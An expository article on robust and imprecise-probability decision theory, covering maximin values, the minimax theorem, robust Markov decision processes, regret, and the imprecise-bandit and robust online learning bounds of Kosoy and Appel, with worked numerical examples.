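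Infinite reward can also leave the agent unable to choose. Suppose going left at a junction is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5. With probability 0.001, a cosmic ray makes the agent go the opposite way from the one it intended, and that outcome is worth 0. The hypothesis contains one distribution for each intention. When the agent evaluates going left, it treats every history in which it goes right as a contradiction, and it does the reverse when it evaluates going right. Both distributions give each direction a positive probability, so both options have infinite expected reward even in the worst case.

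| Action | Distribution for intending left | Distribution for intending right | Worst case, $N=1$ | Worst case, $N=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | $0.3996 + 0.001N$ | $0.999N$ | 0.4006 | $\infty$ |
| Go right | $0.999N$ | $0.4995 + 0.001N$ | 0.5005 | $\infty$ |

With a reward of 1, the agent goes right, as it should. With infinite reward, both actions have infinite value because neither distribution rules out a contradiction.

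A reward of 1 can still lead the agent to contradict a prediction just to get that reward. Suppose the hypothesis contains only one distribution, in which the agent goes left with probability 0.999 and otherwise goes right because of a cosmic ray. Going left then has a value of 0.4006, while going right has a value of 0.999 simply because the hypothesis makes going right unlikely. Kosoy and Appel advise including a separate distribution for each available choice, so that the adversary can always use one that makes the agent's actual choice likely.

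## The value an adversary can force, and regret

The maximin value of a set $S$ of environments is the worst-case expected payoff of the agent's best policy:

$$V^* = \max_\pi \inf_{e \in S} E_{\pi,e}[U],$$

where $U$ is the payoff function on histories. By following the best policy, the agent gets at least $V^*$ in every environment in $S$. Whatever policy it follows, the adversary can hold it to $V^*$, or as close to $V^*$ as we like. The maximum exists under the continuity condition on $S$ that guarantees a best policy. If $U$ lies between 0 and 1, so does $V^*$.

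### Keeping discounted reward between 0 and 1

Suppose the agent receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 in each round $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per round. The sum of the discounted rewards can reach $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Multiplying the sum by $1-\gamma$ brings it back to the usual range:

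$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t.$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so $U$ is a weighted average of the rewards, and a reward of $k$ in every round gives a payoff of $k$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first round has weight 0.1 and the first ten together have weight about 0.65.

With a fixed discount factor and a set of ordinary environments, the factor $1-\gamma$ scales every policy's value equally, so it does not change the agent's choice. But the factor matters for a-measures, which add a guaranteed payoff $b$ to the expected payoff. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 is half of the best possible payoff on the normalised scale and a twentieth of it on the raw scale.

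The factor also matters when we compare agents with different degrees of patience. Losing all reward in the first 100 rounds lowers the normalised value by $1-\gamma^{100}$, which is almost the whole scale at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.9999$. A patient agent can therefore use many rounds to learn how its environment works and lose little value.

### Who moves first

In matching pennies, the agent calls heads or tails and the adversary lays down a coin. The agent gets 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 otherwise.

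| What each side knows | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| The adversary hears the call before laying down the coin | 0 |
| The agent calls at random, and the adversary knows only the probabilities | 0.5 |
| The agent sees the coin before calling | 1 |

Moving second never hurts. If $f(x,y)$ is the agent's payoff when it chooses $x$ and the adversary chooses $y$, then

$$\sup_x \inf_y f(x,y) \leq \inf_y \sup_x f(x,y),$$

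because for any $x$ and $y$, the lowest payoff that $x$ can give is at most $f(x,y)$, which is at most the highest payoff available against $y$.

The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two sides are equal, so that the order of moves no longer matters. In a common general form, it requires the following:

- **Convexity:** both sets of choices are convex, and $f$ is concave in $x$ and convex in $y$.
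- **Compactness:** at least one of the two sets is compact.
- **Continuity:** $f$ is upper semicontinuous in $x$, meaning that it never drops at a limit, and lower semicontinuous in $y$, meaning that it never jumps up at a limit.

Finite games satisfy all three conditions if both players can randomise. Matching pennies without randomisation fails the convexity condition, because players can choose only heads or tails and not a mixture of the two.

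A different game shows why compactness matters. Each player names a whole number, and the agent gets 1 if its number is larger and 0 otherwise. Even if both players randomise, whoever moves second can name a number large enough to win almost every time. The agent's value is therefore 0 if it moves first and 1 if it moves second. Adding "infinity" as the limit of the whole numbers makes the sets of choices compact, but the gap remains if a player who names infinity loses to any whole number and the agent loses when both name it. This is because the payoff is no longer continuous: infinity loses to 5, even though every whole number above 5 beats it.

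The weather bets satisfy the conditions once the agent can randomise. When the agent moves first, the best definite bet guarantees 0.4, and tossing a fair coin to choose the bet guarantees 0.5. When the adversary has to fix the chance of rain first, the agent bets on the likelier weather and gets at least 0.5, with the lowest value when the chance of rain is 0.5. An agent that can randomise therefore has the same guarantee whether it moves first or second.

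Randomising helps only if the adversary cannot respond to the result of the coin toss. For example, the weather cannot depend on an agent's coin toss, but a trader's rivals can respond to the trades they see. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy lets the adversary see the agent's choice in every round. To represent a toss the adversary cannot see, Kosoy treats the probabilities as the agent's choice and the resulting action as part of the outcome.

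### Ambiguity attitudes as a game between two selves

The order of moves can also describe an agent that is cautious about some bets and bold about others. Xia's *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) divides such an agent into two selves, one that seeks uncertainty and one that avoids it.

The simplest case is an agent that values a bet by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected payoffs. Xia interprets this as a game in which a cautious self and an optimistic self each pick a distribution from the same set, and the agent uses a weighted mixture of the two. If the cautious self has a weight of 0.75 and the chance of rain lies between 0.2 and 0.6, a bet that pays 1 if it rains is worth $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. The order of moves makes no difference, because each self's choice affects only its own part of the average.

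Xia then shows that all preferences satisfying the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms, apart from uncertainty aversion, have the form

$$I(f) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \min_{p \in P} E_p[f],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a family of closed, convex sets of distributions. The bold self leads by choosing a set $P$, and the cautious self follows by choosing the worst distribution in it. Suppose the family contains two sets, one with chances of rain from 0.3 to 0.4 and the other with chances from 0.6 to 0.7. A bet on rain is worth 0.6, because the leader picks the second set. A bet on dry weather is also worth 0.6, because the leader picks the first. An even mixture of the two bets pays 0.5 whatever happens, so this agent prefers either bet to the hedge, which violates uncertainty aversion.

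The same preferences have a second representation in which the cautious self is the leader and chooses a set of distributions, and the bold self then picks the best distribution in it. In both representations, giving the leader more sets to choose from brings the agent's attitude closer to the leader's.

If the preferences satisfy only weak certainty independence, the bold self chooses a cost function $c$ from a collection $\mathcal{C}$, and the cautious self then minimises $E_p[f] + c(p)$. A sure payoff $k$ is worth

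$$k + \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \min_p c(p),$$

so the agent preserves constants exactly when the largest of the minimum costs is 0. The other costs may have negative minima. For example, let one cost be 0 for chances of rain from 0.2 to 0.6 and infinite elsewhere, and let another be −0.1 at a chance of 0.6 and infinite elsewhere. The leader never uses the second cost for a sure payoff, since it would lower the value by 0.1. For a bet on rain, however, the second cost gives $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, while the first gives only 0.2. Monotonicity and constant preservation still keep every value within the range of the payoffs.

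Xia also considers the case where the order of moves makes no difference for any option. The value then equals a single minimum, $\min_p (E_p[f] + c_0(p))$, where $c_0(p)$ is the highest cost of $p$ in the collection. This is an ordinary variational preference, so it satisfies uncertainty aversion. An agent that sometimes seeks uncertainty can therefore be represented only by a game in which the minimax equality fails for some option. In the example with two sets, no distribution belongs to both, so a cautious self that moved first could not choose one that was sure to be permitted.

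### Robust Markov decision processes

In each round of a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine a reward and the probabilities of the next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces these probabilities with a set $P(s,a)$ of distributions for each state $s$ and action $a$, and the adversary chooses one distribution from the set. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for solving such processes.

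The calculation starts with any estimate $v(s)$ of the value of each state and repeatedly applies the robust Bellman update:

$$(Tv)(s) = \max_a \left[ (1-\gamma)\,r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in P(s,a)} E_p[v] \right].$$

If the rewards and the estimates lie between 0 and 1, so do the updated estimates, because each is a weighted average of a reward and a lower expectation. The update also brings any two estimates closer together, because if they differ by at most $d$, so do their lower expectations, and the updated estimates differ by at most $\gamma d$. Repeated updates therefore converge to a unique solution, which is the maximin value of each state. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 updates bring any starting estimate between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 of this solution.

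For example, suppose an agent can run a machine at full speed for a reward of 1 per round, or at half speed for 0.5. At full speed, the machine breaks down with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 each round, and a broken machine yields no further reward. At half speed, it never breaks down. If the agent always runs it at full speed, the adversary picks a breakdown probability of 0.2, and the value solves $v = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8v$, which gives about 0.36. Running at half speed is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses half speed. It would choose full speed only if it could rule out breakdown probabilities above 1/9.

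The convergence argument needs more than endpoint normalisation. Suppose there is one state, the reward is always 0, and the transition follows the capped doubling rule instead of a lower expectation over probability distributions. The update becomes

$$v \mapsto 0.9 \min(2v, 1).$$

The equation keeps $v$ between 0 and 1, but it has two solutions, 0 and 0.9. An estimate that starts at 0 stays there, while one that starts at any positive number reaches 0.9, even though the agent never receives a reward. Capped doubling can double the difference between two estimates, and discounting by 0.9 is not enough to reverse this.

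### When the adversary can choose again

In this formulation, the adversary chooses separately for each state and action every time the agent reaches that state. This condition, called rectangularity, makes backward calculation consistent with planning from the start. It also gives the adversary choices that may not exist in the original problem.

Suppose someone tosses a coin twice, and an adversary chooses its chance of heads, $p$, from between 0.2 and 0.8. If $p$ must be the same for both tosses, a bet that pays 1 if the results differ wins with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is lowest at either end of the interval, so the bet is worth 0.32 in the worst case. If the adversary can choose $p$ again after seeing the first toss, it can give the first result a 0.8 chance of repeating, and the bet is worth 0.2. A bet that pays 1 if the results match loses more value when the adversary can choose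 again. Its worst-case value falls from 0.5 to 0.2, because the adversary's best fixed choice against it is a fair coin.

The difference matters more when the agent could learn. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent guesses the result of each toss in a long series. If the chance never changes, the agent can guess whichever side has come up more often, and its share of correct guesses approaches 0.8. If the adversary can choose the chance again before every toss, the agent cannot rely on past results to predict the next one, and it cannot guarantee a long-run share above 0.5.

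Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem later studied a weaker form of rectangularity, in which the adversary chooses together the transitions for all actions in a state. Randomising can then help the agent, as in matching pennies, because the adversary cannot adapt the transition to the action the agent happens to take.

### Regret against a hypothesis

The coin suggests treating each fixed chance as a separate hypothesis instead of merging them into one set. Regret measures how well a policy does under each hypothesis compared with the best policy for that hypothesis. For a belief function $\Theta$ and a payoff function $U$, the regret of policy $\pi$ is

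$$R(\pi, \Theta) = \max_{\pi'} E_{\Theta(\pi')}(U) - E_{\Theta(\pi)}(U).$$

If $\Theta$ satisfies the normalisation condition, both values lie between 0 and 1. The first is at least as high as the second, so regret also lies between 0 and 1.

Adding a constant to every value in a hypothesis leaves regret unchanged, but multiplying every value by $\alpha$ multiplies regret by $\alpha$. If a hypothesis gives every policy a weight of 0.2, and expected payoffs range from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, the worst policy has a regret of 0.2 before normalisation and 1 afterwards. Every policy therefore meets a regret bound of 0.2 before normalisation, but only policies with an expected payoff of at least 0.8 meet it afterwards.

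If the true environment satisfies one of the hypotheses, the agent's expected payoff is at least the maximin value for that hypothesis minus its regret under that hypothesis. If the environment satisfies several hypotheses, the guarantee holds for each of them, including the one with the highest maximin value.

### Learning with a mixture

Kosoy and Appel call a collection of hypotheses learnable if a policy can be chosen for each discount factor $\gamma$ so that its regret under every hypothesis in the collection approaches 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The two fixed chances for the coin are learnable, since the agent can guess whichever side has come up more often. An example of two hypotheses that are not learnable involves a pair of doors. Under one hypothesis, the first door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the second to 0 forever, and under the other the rewards are swapped. The agent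 can open only one door, so it has a regret of 1 under one of the hypotheses, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

For a learnable collection, the agent does not have to find the special policy that learns it. Choosing the best policy for a mixture is enough, provided that every hypothesis in the collection has positive prior weight. Let $\pi_\gamma$ be the policy that learns the collection, and let $\pi^*_\gamma$ be the best policy for the mixture with prior weights $\zeta_i$. Then

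$$\sum_i \zeta_i R(\pi^*_\gamma, \Theta_i) \leq \sum_i \zeta_i R(\pi_\gamma, \Theta_i).$$

This holds because $\pi^*_\gamma$ has the highest average value, and the best value under each hypothesis is the same on both sides. Every term on the left is non-negative, so the regret of $\pi^*_\gamma$ under hypothesis $i$ is at most the right side divided by $\zeta_i$.

It remains to show that the right side approaches 0. Normalisation matters for this step when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$, we choose finitely many hypotheses so that all the others have a total prior weight below $\varepsilon$. Since regret never exceeds 1, the others contribute less than $\varepsilon$ to the sum. The regret under each of the chosen hypotheses approaches 0, so their contribution does too. Without normalisation, hypothesis $i$ could have a prior weight of $2^{-i}$ and a regret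 as large as $4^i$, and the hypotheses with large $i$ could then keep the sum large at every $\gamma$.

Dividing by $\zeta_i$ weakens the guarantee for hypotheses with little prior weight. To guarantee a regret below 0.01 under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001, we need an average regret below 0.00001. The result also does not specify how patient the agent has to be.

### Bandits with imprecise outcomes

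Regret bounds describe how fast an agent learns. The simplest setting is a bandit, in which the agent chooses an action, called an arm, in each of $N$ rounds. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a set of possible outcome distributions, and the agent does not know these sets. In every round, the adversary may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set. Total regret is $N$ times the maximin value of a single round, minus the lowest expected total reward that the adversary can force.

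Kosoy illustrates this with a city's traffic lights. One road leads from a residential area to a beach, another leads to a cinema, and a third crosses both. An arm is a setting of the lights' durations, and the reward is minus the total waiting time. The expected number of trips on the third road is fixed but unknown, as is the expected total of trips to the beach and the cinema. The split between the beach and the cinema may change from day to day and depend on the lights. An ordinary bandit model would need a fixed outcome distribution for each setting, and the usual adversarial models would need the reward to vary regularly with the setting. Kosoy's model only needs the set of possible distributions to vary regularly with the setting.

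*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* makes four assumptions:

1. Each set restricts only the expected value of the outcome. Kosoy can include variances and higher moments by recording powers of the reward as extra parts of the outcome.
2. The restrictions are linear equations, such as "the expected total number of trips is 0.7", and not inequalities.
3. The reward is convex in the outcome, and a small change in the outcome changes it by at most a proportionate amount.
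4. A vector in a space of finite dimension $D_Z$ describes each hypothesis, and the equations depend linearly on this vector. Each hypothesis imposes $D_W$ independent equations.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible, picks the one with the highest maximin value, and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly. If the rewards are at least that value, the agent has no regret. If an adversary makes them lower, the average outcome must violate the equations, which gives the algorithm enough information to discard a substantial part of the plausible set.

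Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret after $N$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}}{S}\sqrt{N} + D_Z^2 C.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of arms, which can be infinite. $C$ is the range of the reward, so a larger reward scale gives a larger bound. $R$ measures the size of the vectors that describe the hypotheses, after a suitable choice of units. $S$ is the sine of an angle between the equations and the boundary of the space of possible outcomes. If the angle is small, a slight error in the equations can move the worst outcome a long way. When the only equation fixes the probability of one event, $S$ is 1, the best case. Regret grows as $\sqrt{N}$, so average regret per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

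Regret grows only logarithmically with $N$ if the hypotheses have a positive gap $g$. This means that whenever a hypothesis recommends the wrong arm, its predictions for that arm differ from the possible outcomes by at least $g$. The other factors are then much larger:

$$\frac{R^2\,D_W^{5/3}\,D_Z^4}{S^2\,g}\ln N + D_Z^2 C.$$

Kosoy also proves lower bounds showing that $D_Z$, $R$ and $S$ have to appear in some form. One of these also explains the second assumption. In a family of examples that approach inequalities as $S$ approaches 0, every algorithm's regret is at least of order $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With 21 dimensions, this is $N^{0.9}$, so average regret per round falls no faster than $N^{-0.1}$. An agent that knows only that an expected value is above some threshold may therefore learn far more slowly than one that knows the value exactly satisfies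 an equation. The thesis leaves open whether $D_W$ has to appear.

### Regret bounds for general robust models

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, drop the requirement of linear equations. A model $M$ assigns a closed, convex set $M(a)$ of outcome distributions to each action $a$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $f^M(a)$ is the lowest expected reward of $a$ under $M$, the regret of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is

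$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta} \left( T \max_a f^M(a) - E_{\theta,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\right] \right),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all environments that always choose from the sets in $M$. Dividing by $T$ gives a number between 0 and 1. The environment may change over time and respond to the agent's earlier actions.

Work on adversarial learning more often compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. If the adversary in repeated matching pennies plays heads 70 per cent of the time, always calling heads would have won 0.7 per round. An agent that called at random and won 0.5 per round has a hindsight regret of 0.2 per round, but no regret relative to the maximin value. Appel and Kosoy use the weaker comparison, with the maximin value, because an earlier result shows that hindsight regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode in some robust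 Markov decision processes.

Appel and Kosoy's bound depends on how hard it is to tell models apart without losing reward. For ordinary models, researchers measure this with a decision-estimation coefficient, which is the regret that remains, under the best choice of action probabilities, against models whose predictions are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the agent's current estimate. When models are sets of distributions, the distance has to be asymmetric. An estimate that the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.5 is at distance 0 from a model that allows anything from 0.2 to 0.6, because any weather that fits the estimate also fits the model. The distance in the other direction is positive. Appel and Kosoy also replace the sharp cut-off at $\varepsilon$ with a gradual one, so models slightly further away still count in part. They call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient,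 $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$.

Their algorithm has regret of at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta.$$

Here $\alpha$ bounds the total amount by which the estimates exceed the true expected rewards, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bounds on the estimates fail. The distance $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{\beta/T}$, where $\beta$ bounds the estimates' total squared distance from a true model.

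When models are sets, $\alpha$ needs separate treatment because an accurate estimate can be much too optimistic, which cannot happen with ordinary models. Suppose a true model specifies only that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the environment always gives 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the model, so it counts as perfectly accurate, but it overestimates the reward in every round.

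Appel and Kosoy control both errors with an imaginary prediction market. Each model has a bettor who profits when the model is true and the market's estimates are far from it. A pessimist profits when the estimates are too high. The algorithm sets the odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning. With $n$ models, this gives $\beta = \ln(2n/\delta)$ and an $\alpha$ that grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

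The bounds determine which problems an agent can learn at a reasonable speed. Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable here if some algorithm has a regret of at most the order of $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1. This is possible if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and suitable estimates exist. It is impossible if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power. The exact rate remains uncertain between the two bounds:

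| How the coefficient shrinks | Upper bound, ignoring estimation errors | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | does not apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

For Kosoy's linear bandits with finitely many actions and outcomes, the new method reduces the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$, the same as for ordinary linear bandits.

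The other application is to robust Markov decision processes that the agent has to learn while acting in them. Most earlier work assumed that each set of transitions is a ball around a central distribution, and that the agent trains on the central process, for example in a simulator. Appel and Kosoy need neither assumption. For $T$ episodes of $H$ rounds each, with $n_S$ states and $n_A$ actions, they obtain a regret of the order of

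$$H\sqrt{n_S^3\,n_A\,T},$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$.

This result uses its own normalisation condition. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so an episode could yield as much as $H$. Appel and Kosoy require only that the adversary has at least one permitted way of behaving that keeps the expected remaining reward at or below 1 from any state, whatever the agent does. The maximin value of an episode is therefore at most 1, even if a less adversarial environment would yield much more. The earlier bound was derived without this condition, which accounts for one of its extra factors of $H$.

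The number of rounds needed can still be very large. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with 100 states, 10 actions and episodes of 10 rounds, the new bound falls below $T$, the maximum possible regret, only after about a billion episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ in this setting.
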